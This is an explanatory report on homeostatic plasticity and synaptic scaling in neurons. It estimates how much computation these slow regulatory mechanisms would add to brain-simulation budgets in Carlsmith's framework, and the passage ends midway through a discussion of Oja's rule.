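# Homeostatic plasticity and synaptic scaling in estimates of brain computation

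## How neurons regulate their synapses and excitability

### Why activity needs regulating

A neuron can have up to 100,000 synapses, the junctions where a spike (a brief electrical pulse) in one cell releases a chemical transmitter onto the next. The synaptic weight measures how strongly a spike arriving at a synapse affects the receiving neuron. Learning appears to depend largely on changes in these weights. The most studied kind of change is Hebbian plasticity, in which a weight changes according to the joint activity of the two neurons that the synapse connects. It strengthens inputs that help make the receiving neuron fire and weakens ineffective ones.

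Hebbian plasticity reinforces itself. A strengthened synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, so the two cells fire together more often and the synapse strengthens again. When theorists first tried to store information in simulated networks with Hebbian rules, activity rose until the neurons saturated. *The Self-Tuning Neuron* (Turrigiano, 2008) describes a second problem. Once one input drives the neuron strongly, unrelated inputs often happen to be active when it fires. Those synapses strengthen too, although no event in the environment linked the inputs, and the weights stop storing specific information.

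Homeostatic plasticity is slow change in a neuron or its synapses that pushes the neuron's activity back towards a typical level, called the set point. Its best-understood form is synaptic scaling, in which a neuron strengthens or weakens its incoming synapses together.

### The discovery of synaptic scaling

Gina Turrigiano's laboratory reported synaptic scaling in 1998 in cultured cortical neurons, which form networks of excitatory and inhibitory cells that fire spontaneously. The experimenters blocked all activity in some cultures. In others they blocked inhibition, which at first raised firing rates.

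The researchers measured the effect on synapses by recording miniature currents, the tiny responses to a single packet of transmitter released without a spike. The size of a miniature current indicates the strength of the synapse that produced it. Silencing the neurons made these currents larger without altering their time course. Blocking inhibition made them smaller over 48 hours, by which time firing rates had returned close to control values. In both cases the whole distribution of sizes appeared to scale by a common factor, as if each synapse had changed in proportion to its initial strength.

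Many laboratories have since reproduced the basic effect. Fong, Newman and colleagues (2015), in *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking*, silenced cortical cultures for 24 hours with tetrodotoxin, which blocks spikes, and found miniature currents averaging 147% of their control size. But miniature currents are only a proxy for the effect of an arriving spike. In the hippocampal cultures studied in *Homeostatic regulation of spontaneous and evoked synaptic transmission in two steps*, silencing raised the average miniature current from 11.6 to 15.6 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere), but spike-evoked currents did not grow. A larger miniature current alone is therefore weak evidence that the working synaptic weight has risen by the same percentage.

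### The feedback loop

Calcium flows into the cell body with each spike, so its concentration there tracks recent firing. In the pathway that Turrigiano sets out, a drop in firing lowers this calcium, which reduces the activity of CaMKIV, an enzyme in the nucleus. Lower CaMKIV activity allows more transcription of genes whose products increase the number of AMPA receptors at synapses. These receptors carry most of the fast excitatory current in the brain. With more of them, each packet of transmitter has a larger effect, so the neuron fires more and calcium returns to its former level. Drugs that block transcription prevent scaling even in its first four hours.

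Scaling down depends on a different enzyme from scaling up, Plk2, which triggers the breakdown of a scaffolding protein at the synapse, and it does not need several of the molecules that scaling up requires. Turrigiano suggests that the set point may be the firing rate at which two factors balance, one produced at low activity that adds receptors and one produced at high activity that removes them. The set point would then need no molecule of its own, and a change in either factor would move it.

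By 2026, researchers had linked many more molecules to homeostatic plasticity, many of which are also involved in Hebbian plasticity. *Convergence and divergence of molecular mechanisms in Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity* (Feighan, Thakare and colleagues, 2026) describes stargazin, a protein that anchors AMPA receptors at the synapse, as a switch used in both processes. Enzymes add phosphate groups to it during scaling up and Hebbian strengthening, and remove them during scaling down and Hebbian weakening. This overlap supports the usual modelling choice of letting both kinds of plasticity act on a single weight, but there is also evidence against that choice. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports two types of transmission site in mouse visual cortex that contribute differently to miniature and spike-evoked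 currents. If homeostatic plasticity acts mainly on one type and Hebbian plasticity on the other, a single weight per synapse does not capture their separate effects.

### A simple rule, with an example

A short equation captures the idealised form of scaling:

dw/dt = a · w · (target rate − measured rate)

The weight of one synapse is w, and dw/dt is its rate of change. The target rate is the set point, the measured rate is the neuron's own firing averaged over a long window, and a is a small positive constant that sets the speed of the correction. When the neuron fires too little, the bracket is positive and the weight grows, and when it fires too much, the weight shrinks. Dividing both sides by w shows that every synapse on the neuron changes by the same percentage, because only w differs between them. A simulation could therefore store one slowly changing factor per neuron, which affects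 the computing resources it needs.

The culture data give a rough value for a. If the target is 5 spikes per second, a silenced neuron has a constant error of 5 spikes per second. Growth to 147% in 24 hours is about 1.6% per hour, so a ≈ 0.0032 per hour for each spike per second of error.

Now take a neuron with three synapses of weight 1, 2 and 4, whose firing has fallen from 5 to 3 spikes per second because its inputs have become quieter. In the first hour every weight grows by about 0.64%. If firing rises in proportion to the weights, the error shrinks as they grow, and the correction slows down:

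| Time | Common factor | Weights | Firing (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00, 2.00, 4.00 | 3.0 |
| 48 hours | 1.27 | 1.27, 2.55, 5.09 | 3.8 |
| One week | 1.59 | 1.59, 3.19, 6.38 | 4.8 |
| Final state | 1.67 | 1.67, 3.33, 6.67 | 5.0 |

Proportional scaling keeps the strongest synapse four times as strong as the weakest throughout. Adding an equal amount to each synapse would have restored firing just as well, with final weights of 2.56, 3.56 and 5.56, but the ratio of strongest to weakest would have fallen to about 2.2. If earlier learning had made the third synapse strong because its input was informative, the additive correction would have partly erased the effect of that learning by reducing the synapse's relative strength.

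Engineers call this kind of control integral feedback. The logarithm of the weight accumulates the error over time, and adjustment stops only when the error reaches zero. Turrigiano regards it as the most robust design for such a system, but noted that nobody knew whether or how neurons compute the integral. Under this rule, if a drug keeps a neuron silent, the error never reaches zero and the neuron's weights keep growing. Something similar happens in tissue. *Progressive Circuit Hyperexcitability in Mouse Neocortical Slice Cultures* reports that slices silenced for up to ten days still had raised excitability three days after the drug was removed.

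Recovery in the example takes about a week, whereas firing in the 1998 cultures returned to baseline within two days of the loss of inhibition. The comparison is crude because the perturbations differ and the real response may not be linear, but it fits with other evidence that mechanisms besides scaling also help restore firing.

### Intrinsic plasticity

A neuron can also recover its firing without changing its synapses, through intrinsic plasticity, a lasting change in how readily it fires for a given input. Intrinsic plasticity works through ion channels, the pores in the cell membrane that carry electrical current. In 1999 Turrigiano's laboratory silenced cortical cultures for two days and then injected current directly into pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. The deprived neurons began firing at lower currents than controls and fired faster at any given current.

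Two channel types accounted for the shift. The density of sodium current, which drives the rising phase of a spike, rose by 33%, while persistent potassium current, which restrains firing, fell by 37%. Calcium currents and transient potassium currents did not change. The experimenters then added the two changes to a model neuron to test whether they were enough to cause the shift. The current needed to make the model fire fell from 45 to 30 picoamperes, and the model fired faster at a given input.

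The loop has the same form as before, with the firing threshold in place of the weights:

dθ/dt = b · (measured rate − target rate)

where θ is the smallest input current that makes the neuron fire and b is a positive constant that sets the speed. Suppose a neuron fires at 0.2 spikes per second for every picoampere above its threshold. With an input of 60 picoamperes and a threshold of 45 it fires at 3 spikes per second. Lowering the threshold to 35 restores the target of 5. The three synapses from the earlier example would keep their weights of 1, 2 and 4, and the neuron would have adjusted a single number.

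Intrinsic plasticity also occurs in living animals. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* reports that after activity was blocked in the living hippocampus, neurons fired more for a given injected current, in both juveniles and adults. Intrinsic plasticity can also be fast. *Kv1.1 contributes to a rapid homeostatic plasticity of intrinsic excitability* reports that short periods of burst firing in living hippocampal neurons were enough to cause a long-lasting drop in excitability. The drop depended partly on one type of potassium channel and was larger when the neuron had fired more spikes.

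Modelling work gives a reason for neurons to have both intrinsic plasticity and synaptic scaling. In the simulations of *Homeostatic mechanisms regulate distinct aspects* (2020), intrinsic plasticity was essential for firing rates to rebound after a loss of input, while synaptic scaling was crucial for restoring correlations between neurons. That result comes from one model of cortex, but *Excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis and bifurcation control in the Wilson-Cowan model of cortical dynamics* reaches a compatible conclusion using a different approach, finding that plasticity of firing thresholds robustly held mean firing rates steady whatever the level of input. A simulation with only one of the two mechanisms might keep average activity in range but still lose some of the network's structure.

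### Evidence from living animals

Turrigiano wrote in 2008 that nobody had yet directly shown firing rates returning to a set point in an intact brain. Most of the evidence at the time came from synapses. Blocking activity in the optic nerve for two days enlarged miniature currents in the visual cortex of young rodents, and the currents shrank again once the nerve recovered. The response also depended on the method of deprivation. Silencing the retina caused synaptic scaling in the upper layers of visual cortex, but sewing the eyelid shut raised intrinsic excitability there instead.

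*Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes an experiment in which Hengen and colleagues recorded continuously from the visual cortex of juvenile rats before and after closing one eye. Average firing dropped and then returned to its earlier level. Each neuron went back to its own previous rate, and these rates differed from cell to cell. Each neuron therefore seems to have its own set point, so a model cannot assign one value to the whole cortex.

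Neurons also lower their firing rates when they become too active. *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis* describes recordings in freely moving animals whose visual cortex had become overactive. The neurons' firing rates fell back to their individual set points, and their synapses scaled down. Sleep promotes this downward recovery, while upward recovery takes place during active waking.

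Recovery is less uniform in adult cortex. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) tracked individual neurons in adult mice after removing an eye. Only a fraction of the excitatory neurons recovered their activity, and the inhibitory neurons showed no recovery. The excitatory neurons that recovered had tended to fire together before the eye was removed. The idea that every neuron independently regulates its own firing rate fits these results less well than it fits the juvenile recordings.

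### How slow the regulation is

Turrigiano estimates that homeostatic regulation requires a neuron to average its activity over minutes to hours, whereas information transfer takes milliseconds to minutes. Receptor numbers begin to change within a few hours of silencing. Most experiments show clear scaling after 4 to 24 hours, and the effect grows as silencing continues. Some component steps are faster. Feighan and colleagues cite a loss of phosphate groups from stargazin within two hours of the start of overactivity, and in hippocampal neurons the probability that a synapse releases transmitter can fall within two hours of increased local activity. Signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, seem to arrive later. The glial molecule TNFα, which helps sustain scaling up, did not accumulate measurably in silenced cultures until after 48 hours.

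These figures are uncertain because many experiments apply a drug for one or two days and measure only once, at the end. The measurement can show that a change has happened by then, but it reveals little about when the change began. This uncertainty hardly affects whether scaling counts as slow, since hours are so much longer than the milliseconds of a spike. Researchers separately dispute whether a process this slow can restrain Hebbian plasticity without help from faster mechanisms.

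### Does every synapse scale by the same factor?

The claim that scaling multiplies every synaptic weight by the same factor is based on comparing distributions of miniature currents. Experimenters rank the currents from treated and untreated cultures by size, then compare the currents at each rank. If the claim is correct, the ratio of treated to untreated current should be the same at every rank.

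Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues (2024), in *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, found that scaling was not uniform. After they blocked AMPA receptors in cortical cultures, the ratio rose from about 1.2 among the smaller currents to 1.5 among the largest. Earlier work had found the same pattern after blocking spikes. *Diverging from the norm* calls this divergent scaling and puts the factor close to 1 for the smallest currents. Part of the steep rise at the bottom of the ranking is an artefact, because recording equipment misses currents below a certain size, but the slow climb across most of the distribution is harder to explain this way. Other measurements support uniform scaling. Venkatesan, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Scaling of Synaptic Molecules within Functional Zones of an Excitatory Synapse*, labelled synaptic proteins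 in hippocampal cultures with antibodies and reported robust multiplicative scaling of several scaffolding molecules.

Neither method follows individual synapses from before the treatment to after it, so neither shows how each one changes. If the ratio depends on size alone, its variation has modest practical consequences. For example, a synapse four times as strong as another would end up five times as strong if the stronger one were scaled by 1.5 and the weaker one by 1.2. This would exaggerate the stored difference but preserve the order. The scaling rule would need a factor that varies with w, but it still wouldn't require a separate measurement at each synapse.

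### Does firing or neurotransmission trigger it?

Researchers disagree about what triggers synaptic scaling. In the original account, a neuron responds to its own firing rate. But the standard experiment blocks spikes, which also stops most transmitter release, so it cannot show whether the neuron is responding to a lack of firing or a lack of input.

Fong and colleagues separated the effects of firing from those of AMPA receptor activation. They blocked AMPA receptors with the drug CNQX in cultures whose neurons carried a light-sensitive channel. A computer calculated the firing rate every 10 milliseconds and briefly flashed blue light whenever the rate fell below its pre-drug level. This kept firing normal for the full 24 hours while the receptors remained blocked. Miniature currents still grew, by an amount statistically indistinguishable from that in cultures given CNQX without the light.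 Calcium signals in the cell bodies also resembled normal ones, which is direct evidence against the loop that starts with a fall in calcium there. When the researchers instead silenced the neurons and used another drug to boost the remaining AMPA currents, scaling became weaker.

In a serious counterexample, other researchers applied tetrodotoxin only to the cell body of a single neuron, leaving its inputs active, and AMPA receptors still accumulated throughout its dendrites, the branches that receive input. Fong and colleagues could not say precisely why their result differed. In other experiments, reducing one neuron's firing with an added potassium channel caused no scaling up, which agrees with Fong's result. Work in living animals does not support a simple firing trigger either. In *Two distinct mechanisms for experience-dependent homeostasis* (2018), miniature currents grew after visual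 deprivation only if spontaneous firing continued. On balance, the evidence favours neurotransmission as the main trigger for scaling up excitatory synapses, but the trigger for scaling down is much less settled.

Inhibitory synapses fit the original theory better. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues found that silencing cut miniature inhibitory currents roughly in half, by a largely uniform factor, and that restoring firing with light prevented the change even with AMPA receptors blocked. They propose that inhibitory scaling is the better candidate for regulating firing rate. One reviewer, in comments published with the first version of *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, objected that such a regulator need not be multiplicative, or even synaptic, since changes in membrane excitability could also regulate firing rate. The objection is sound, and the 1999 results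 on ion channels illustrate it.

If each excitatory synapse responds to the transmission it receives, the scaling rule must replace the measured rate with a separate running average at every synapse. A simulation would then lose the computational saving that comes from using a shared factor. Turrigiano points out that such a local mechanism would also tend to undo Hebbian changes, because it would weaken the synapses that learning had strengthened. Local and cell-wide responses are hard to distinguish in drug experiments, because blocking all synapses at once makes a local response look cell-wide.

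### Growth and loss of synapses

Neurons also regulate how many synapses they have. Lu, Diaz-Pier and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity*, tracked the same stretches of dendrite in slices of mouse hippocampus for three days and counted spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. A low dose of a drug that partly blocked AMPA receptors increased spine density, which is the compensation a homeostatic rule predicts when neurons receive less input. A dose 250 times higher blocked the receptors almost completely and reduced spine density instead.

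They then simulated a network of 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons in which connections between excitatory cells could form and disappear. Calcium rose with each spike and then decayed. Its deviation from a set point controlled the number of synapses and, in some runs, also scaled their weights multiplicatively. With a growth rule fitted to the slice results and no scaling, about half of the excitatory neurons fell silent and lost their connections while the network was forming. The modellers had to inject a temporary current to get the network past that stage.

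Scaling could solve the same problem once the network had matured. When a loss of input silenced some neurons, scaling strengthened their remaining connections, which returned the neurons to the level of activity at which new synapses form. Under excessive stimulation, scaling weakened the existing connections, and the neurons lost fewer of them.

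## What slow regulation costs in arithmetic operations

### The cost as a share of signalling

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. The estimate assumes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros), 0.1 to 1 spikes arriving at each synapse per second, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike. Multiplying these gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for signalling at synapses.

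Carlsmith budgets for learning as a whole. The figures below for homeostatic plasticity alone are not Carlsmith's, though they use the same baseline. Suppose regulation costs k FLOPs at each synapse every T seconds, while signalling costs c FLOPs per spike at r spikes per second. Each synapse then needs k/T FLOP/s for regulation and r · c for signalling, so regulation adds the fraction

added fraction = k / (T · r · c)

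The number of synapses cancels out, so uncertainty about it does not affect regulation's share of the operations. That share rises as the firing rate falls, because regulation on a fixed schedule takes the same number of operations at any firing rate.

In the simplest case, a simulation multiplies every synaptic weight by a scaling factor once an hour, which takes 2.8e10 to 2.8e11 FLOP/s. If each spike through a synapse takes 1 FLOP, scaling adds 0.03% to the computation needed for signalling at 1 spike per second, and 0.3% at 0.1 spikes per second. The table gives results for other intervals.

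| Interval between updates | Regulation (FLOP/s) | Relative to signalling at 1 FLOP per spike | Relative to signalling at 100 FLOPs per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00001% to 0.0001% |
| One hour | 2.8e10 to 2.8e11 | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.0003% to 0.003% |
| One minute | 1.7e12 to 1.7e13 | 1.7% to 17% | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| One second | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1 to 10 times | 1% to 10% |
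| One millisecond | 1e17 to 1e18 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10 to 100 times |

The operation is the same in every row, but updating every millisecond takes 3.6 million times as many FLOP/s as updating every hour. The last row describes a simulation that updates every synapse at a fixed time-step, whether or not a spike has arrived. For a learning rule that uses X FLOPs per synapse per millisecond, Carlsmith gives the same range, X times 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s.

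The speed of synaptic scaling suggests that an hourly update is enough. In the earlier worked example, a neuron close to its set point closes about 1.6% of the remaining gap each hour. Even a daily update would not overshoot, because it would close only about 38% of the gap at a time. Some homeostatic changes appear within two hours, and a cautious modeller might update every minute to follow them, which would require up to 17% as many operations as the smallest signalling budget. Updates every second or faster would need a justification other than the speed of scaling.

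### How elaborate the rule could be

Regulation doubles the signalling budget when k, the FLOPs per synapse for each regulatory update, equals r · c · T, the FLOPs the synapse uses for signalling between updates. At 1 FLOP per spike, regulation would have to use 360 to 3,600 FLOPs per synapse per hour, or about 9,000 to 86,000 per day. At 100 FLOPs per spike, it would have to use 36,000 to 360,000 per hour.

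The scaling rule falls far below this. Even if every synapse does the whole calculation separately, each update takes about 4 FLOPs per synapse: a subtraction to find the error, two multiplications to turn the error into a weight change, and an addition to apply it. Hourly updates add at most 1.1%. Letting the scaling factor vary with synaptic strength, as the evidence for divergent scaling suggests, would take a few more operations.

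A more serious complication arises if neurotransmission triggers scaling, because each synapse then needs its own running average. A simulation can often calculate these averages with little computation. All of a neuron's outgoing synapses receive the same spikes, so they can share a single record of its firing, which the hourly update can adjust for the strength of each synapse. This shortcut fails if the rule depends on the exact history of transmission at each synapse, including chance failures to release transmitter. Counting events separately at every synapse would take one addition per arriving spike. That equals all the computation used for signalling if signalling takes 1 FLOP per spike, and 1% of it if signalling takes 100.

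### One shared factor per neuron

Uniform scaling needs only one stored factor, or gain, per neuron. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, so one multiplication per neuron per hour takes 2.8e7 FLOP/s. This is between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the rate needed to scale each synapse separately.

The gain must still act on the neuron's inputs. A simulation could multiply each arriving spike by the gain, but that adds 1 FLOP each time a spike passes through a synapse. It could instead multiply each neuron's summed excitatory input once per millisecond, for 1e14 FLOP/s. Writing the gain into the stored weights once an hour takes the least arithmetic, but it again requires updating every synapse, at 2.8e10 to 2.8e11 FLOP/s. A shared gain therefore saves little arithmetic. Its main advantage is that the simulation needs only one activity measurement and one correction per neuron.

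### Measuring activity

A running average is a common way to track a neuron's firing rate. Each update takes about 3 FLOPs: one to subtract the old average from the current activity, one to multiply the difference by a small constant, and one to add the result to the old average. Updating every millisecond takes 3e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, at least a thousand times as much as the hourly scaling that uses the average.

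Most of that work is unnecessary because the average only decays between spikes, at a known rate. The simulation can apply the accumulated decay all at once at the next spike. With a stored table of decay factors, each update still takes about 3 FLOPs but happens only when the neuron fires, so the total falls to between 3e10 and 3e11 FLOP/s. A plain spike counter that the simulation reads and resets every hour reduces this further, to between 1e10 and 1e11 FLOP/s.

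Many simulations already update each neuron every millisecond to decide whether it fires. Carlsmith's default for this step is Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model, which uses 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Running a sensor at every time-step would add only about 23% to that total.

### Intrinsic plasticity and memory

A model can represent intrinsic plasticity with a few slow parameters per neuron, such as a firing threshold and the densities of several ion channels. Updating ten parameters per neuron every hour, at 5 FLOPs each, would take 1.4e9 FLOP/s. Updating them every second would take 5e12 FLOP/s, which is half of the lowest signalling estimate and 0.005% of the highest. A changed threshold adds no operations to signalling, because the neuron model already compares its voltage with a threshold.

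Slow regulation also needs little memory. A gain, an activity average, a set point and ten intrinsic parameters make 13 numbers per neuron, or about 5 terabytes for the whole brain at 4 bytes each. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision is adequate for signalling, and at one byte per synapse the weights alone fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Storing a one-byte activity average at every synapse would double that. In practice, memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Carlsmith reports that Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of one brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step.

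Slow changes also need more numerical precision than fast signalling. In the earlier example, the weights grew by about 0.64% in the first hour. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible levels. For a weight at level 50, that growth is about a third of a level, so rounding would discard it every hour. One remedy is to accumulate each neuron's gain in a higher-precision number and rewrite the weights only when the change is large enough to survive rounding.

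### Costs in existing models

Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, counted the operations in simulated networks of spiking neurons. Their formula counts an update for every neuron at every time-step. Each update takes from about 5 FLOPs in a model that tracks only voltage to about 120 in one that also tracks ion channels. Delivering a spike across a synapse takes about 2 FLOPs and moves 32 bytes of data. A shorter time-step requires more neuron updates but doesn't change the number of spikes, so only the operations for updating neurons increase.

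The formula assumes fixed synapses, and Bossard and colleagues note that plasticity requires additional terms. Adding one multiplication per synapse per hour to their neuron model with the fewest operations, at Carlsmith's synapse counts and firing rates, raises the total by 0.004% to 0.04%. Reading and rewriting each synapse's 8-byte weight every hour moves 0.01% to 0.14% as many bytes as spike delivery does.

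Large simulations still leave out slow plasticity, partly because they run too slowly for it to take effect. Bossard and colleagues cite a model of one human cortical hemisphere that needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to produce 10 seconds of activity, so it runs roughly 90 times slower than real time. A detailed model of rat somatosensory cortex needs about six days for 10 minutes of activity. At the rat model's speed, the two days in which the 1998 cultures recovered their firing rates would take nearly five years to simulate, with almost all of that time spent on signalling.

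In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as the human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen and sustained 2.4e16 FLOP/s. The synapses are static because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too thin to set plasticity parameters reliably across a whole brain, so the omission is not evidence of how much computation plasticity needs. They report a core computation time of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds but not how much biological time this covered, so the simulation's speed relative to real time is unknown. If it ran in real time, rescaling all 100 trillion weights once an hour would take about a millionth of the arithmetic rate that the machine sustained.

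Memory would be a bigger obstacle to plasticity in CerebroSim. The simulator can avoid storing synapses by regenerating their targets, delays and weights from a random seed whenever a neuron fires. In tests on under 1% of the modelled brain regions, this method and a compressed index cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. The method assumes fixed weights. A seed cannot reproduce learned changes to individual synapses, so Hebbian plasticity would break it. Synaptic scaling would still work if each neuron's synapses shared one scaling factor, because the simulator could regenerate the original weights and multiply them by that factor. Storing the factors at 4 bytes each would take about 19 megabytes per node, and the simulator would have to apply them during signalling.

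Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added homeostasis to small artificial neural networks by giving each unit a slowly changing activation threshold and a target of being active on 12% of examples. Leon ranks its overhead among the lowest of the seven mechanisms tested but gives no percentage. The added computation grows with the number of units times the number of examples in a training batch, and the network stores one threshold per unit. One of the tasks had 40,000 inputs, so each unit's weighted sum took about 80,000 FLOPs per example. Checking whether the unit was active and adding the result to a count adds about 2 FLOPs, or 0.0025%.

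Homeostasis requires little extra arithmetic in Leon's networks, even though the thresholds adjust throughout training. Every unit uses all its weights on every example, so one measurement adds very little to the tens of thousands of multiplications. In the brain baseline, by contrast, a typical synapse receives a spike only once every 1 to 10 seconds, so updating every millisecond would mean thousands of updates per spike.

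### Could the right budget be zero?

Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a distinction that could remove even these few operations from an estimate. According to *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, notes from Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Carlsmith's report, capturing everything the brain does would include biological homeostasis, but an estimate could cover only what matters for computation. A living synapse has to hold its strength steady while the cell replaces its worn-out proteins, upkeep that computer memory doesn't need to store a number. Carlsmith similarly allows that some of the molecular machinery at synapses may serve only to maintain the synaptic weight.

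Marblestone's best example is a small circuit in the crustacean stomach that produces rhythmic activity. Gene expression in equivalent neurons varies widely from crab to crab, but the levels are correlated within each animal. This suggests that many combinations work and that the cells' internal mechanisms move them towards one. Standard neuron equations reproduce the rhythms well without simulating this process. If homeostatic plasticity serves the same purpose in the cortex, a programmer can supply working parameters and leave out the regulation.

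This argument works well for a system that has finished learning. Carlsmith points out that tasks such as tying shoes need little learning once a person knows how, and that many tasks end before slow mechanisms can act. CerebroSim's model of a healthy brain also fired stably with fixed synapses. But Marblestone's remark concerns biological homeostasis in general, and treating synaptic scaling as irrelevant requires a further inference. The stomach circuit is also a poor guide to a cortex that keeps changing its own synaptic weights.

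Carlsmith holds that an estimate covering every task the brain can do must include all forms of learning, since learning is one of those tasks. A model that learns by Hebbian plasticity needs some stabiliser to prevent runaway strengthening of synapses. Leon's results suggest that activity regulation can help other kinds of learning too. On a classification task with some deliberately wrong labels, the plain network fitted its training data but never classified new examples reliably. With homeostasis alone, the network reached perfect accuracy on new examples after about 2,570 training steps.

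That does not show that homeostasis is necessary. When Leon let the networks use only 35% of their connections, seven of twelve configurations without homeostasis also reached perfect accuracy. On a second task, the network succeeded by epoch 137 without homeostasis and by epoch 69 with it (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Leon's networks also learn by gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce error and lacks the runaway tendency of a Hebbian rule. A learning system may need some way to keep activity in range, but it does not have to use the same method as the brain.

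### Normalisation as a substitute

Engineers usually stabilise artificial networks with normalisation, which rescales the activity of units to a standard mean and spread. Batch normalisation calculates these statistics for each unit across a batch of training examples. Dividing a unit's summed input by its spread is equivalent to dividing all its incoming weights by the same number. Like synaptic scaling, this preserves the weights' relative strengths. Layer normalisation calculates the statistics across all the units in a layer, separately for each example. Both methods act immediately, whereas synaptic scaling takes hours.

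After training, batch normalisation uses fixed statistics, which engineers can merge into the weights so that it adds no arithmetic. This corresponds to budgeting zero operations for homeostatic regulation in a brain model that has stopped learning. Layer normalisation still runs after training and takes about 7 FLOPs per unit. For a unit with 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, similar to the number of synapses on a typical neuron, the weighted sum takes 2,000 to 20,000 FLOPs, so layer normalisation adds between 0.035% and 0.35%.

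In a spiking brain model, normalisation at seven FLOPs per neuron every millisecond would take 7e14 FLOP/s, at least 2,500 times as much computation as rescaling every synapse once an hour.

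## Why the cost could be higher, and what that would do to AI forecasts

### Fast variables behind slow changes

Regulation takes few operations mainly because a simulation can update it rarely. But a change that takes hours to appear may depend on much faster calculations. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Adam Marblestone gives the example of learning rules in which a synapse strengthens only if both neurons fire and dopamine is present within a few seconds. The synapse needs a temporary flag to record the joint firing, and setting that flag could take a lot of fast computation even if the effects come much later. Carlsmith also accepts that rare changes can depend on variables that need frequent updates.

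The equivalent for homeostatic plasticity would be a fading record of recent transmission at each synapse. Updating this record whenever a spike arrives would take about 3 FLOPs, which is three times the compute for signalling if signalling takes 1 FLOP per spike, or 3% of it if signalling takes 100. Updating every synapse's record each millisecond would take 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's whole range. But the simulation can wait and apply the accumulated fading at the next spike, as it can with a neuron's running average.

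Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the crustacean stomach circuit, makes a broader objection in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020). Researchers often treat short-term and long-term changes as separate, partly because every experiment has a fixed length and early computers could not simulate fast dynamics over long periods. In the brain, fast and slow processes affect each other. Modellers can hold the slow variables fixed and compute only the fast ones if the network is stationary for a while, but Marder says it never really is on slower timescales. She was discussing neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, but the same reasoning applies to homeostatic plasticity.

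How much this matters depends on how far the slow variables drift between updates. Even in fully silenced cultures, synapses strengthened by only about 1.6% per hour, or 0.03% per minute. Holding them fixed for a minute should usually be harmless, except in a circuit close to a point where its behaviour changes abruptly. Marder warns that such points will occur in a model that uses three types of ion channel to reproduce a neuron with eight, whereas real circuits move smoothly between modes such as slow and fast walking.

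Fixing that problem would require a more detailed neuron model, and most of the extra computation would simulate fast electrical activity. Carlsmith's figure for a standard ion-channel model of every neuron is about 1e17 FLOP/s, compared with 1e15 for the simpler default. Marder's objection could therefore justify a much higher estimate for the brain without making slow regulation a large part of it.

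### Many slow processes at once

Marblestone also finds it hard to rule out that slow processes are so numerous and interact in such complex ways that together they need a lot of computation. The example in the notes is neuropeptides, signalling molecules with many varieties in the cortex.

If every synapse had 30 slow variables that all affected one another, each update would involve about 900 interactions. At 2 FLOPs per interaction, hourly updates would take 0.5 to 5 times as many operations as signalling if signalling takes 1 FLOP per spike, and 0.5% to 5% as many if it takes 100. Updating every minute would take 60 times as many operations as updating hourly. Marblestone's scenario is therefore possible, but it requires many variables, dense interactions and a separate set of variables at each synapse.

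Neuropeptides probably don't meet the last condition, because they diffuse through the space between cells and often act on whole groups of cells. They are also released rarely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that releasing one packet takes several hundred spikes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019), Zador, a neuroscientist, argues that global signals and slower processes add little computation, in part because a global signal takes fewer bits to specify.

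Some models give each synapse several variables that interact on different timescales, to help it learn new things without losing old memories. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that these models need 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse. The low end comes from a study that added 30 variables per synapse and increased running time by only 1.5 to 2 times. Marblestone's best guess for the brain is 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, and he would find a figure in the thousands very strange.

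### Is homeostatic plasticity too slow to stabilise learning?

The best evidence for frequent updates comes from models of Hebbian plasticity. A classic example is Oja's rule, which combines Hebbian strengthening with a stabilising term:

dw/dt = η · (x · y − w · y²)

Here x is the firing rate of the input, y is the firing rate of the receiving neuron, and η sets the speed of learning. The first term strengthens the synapse when both neurons are active. The second weakens it and grows with the square of y, so it eventually becomes as large as the first.

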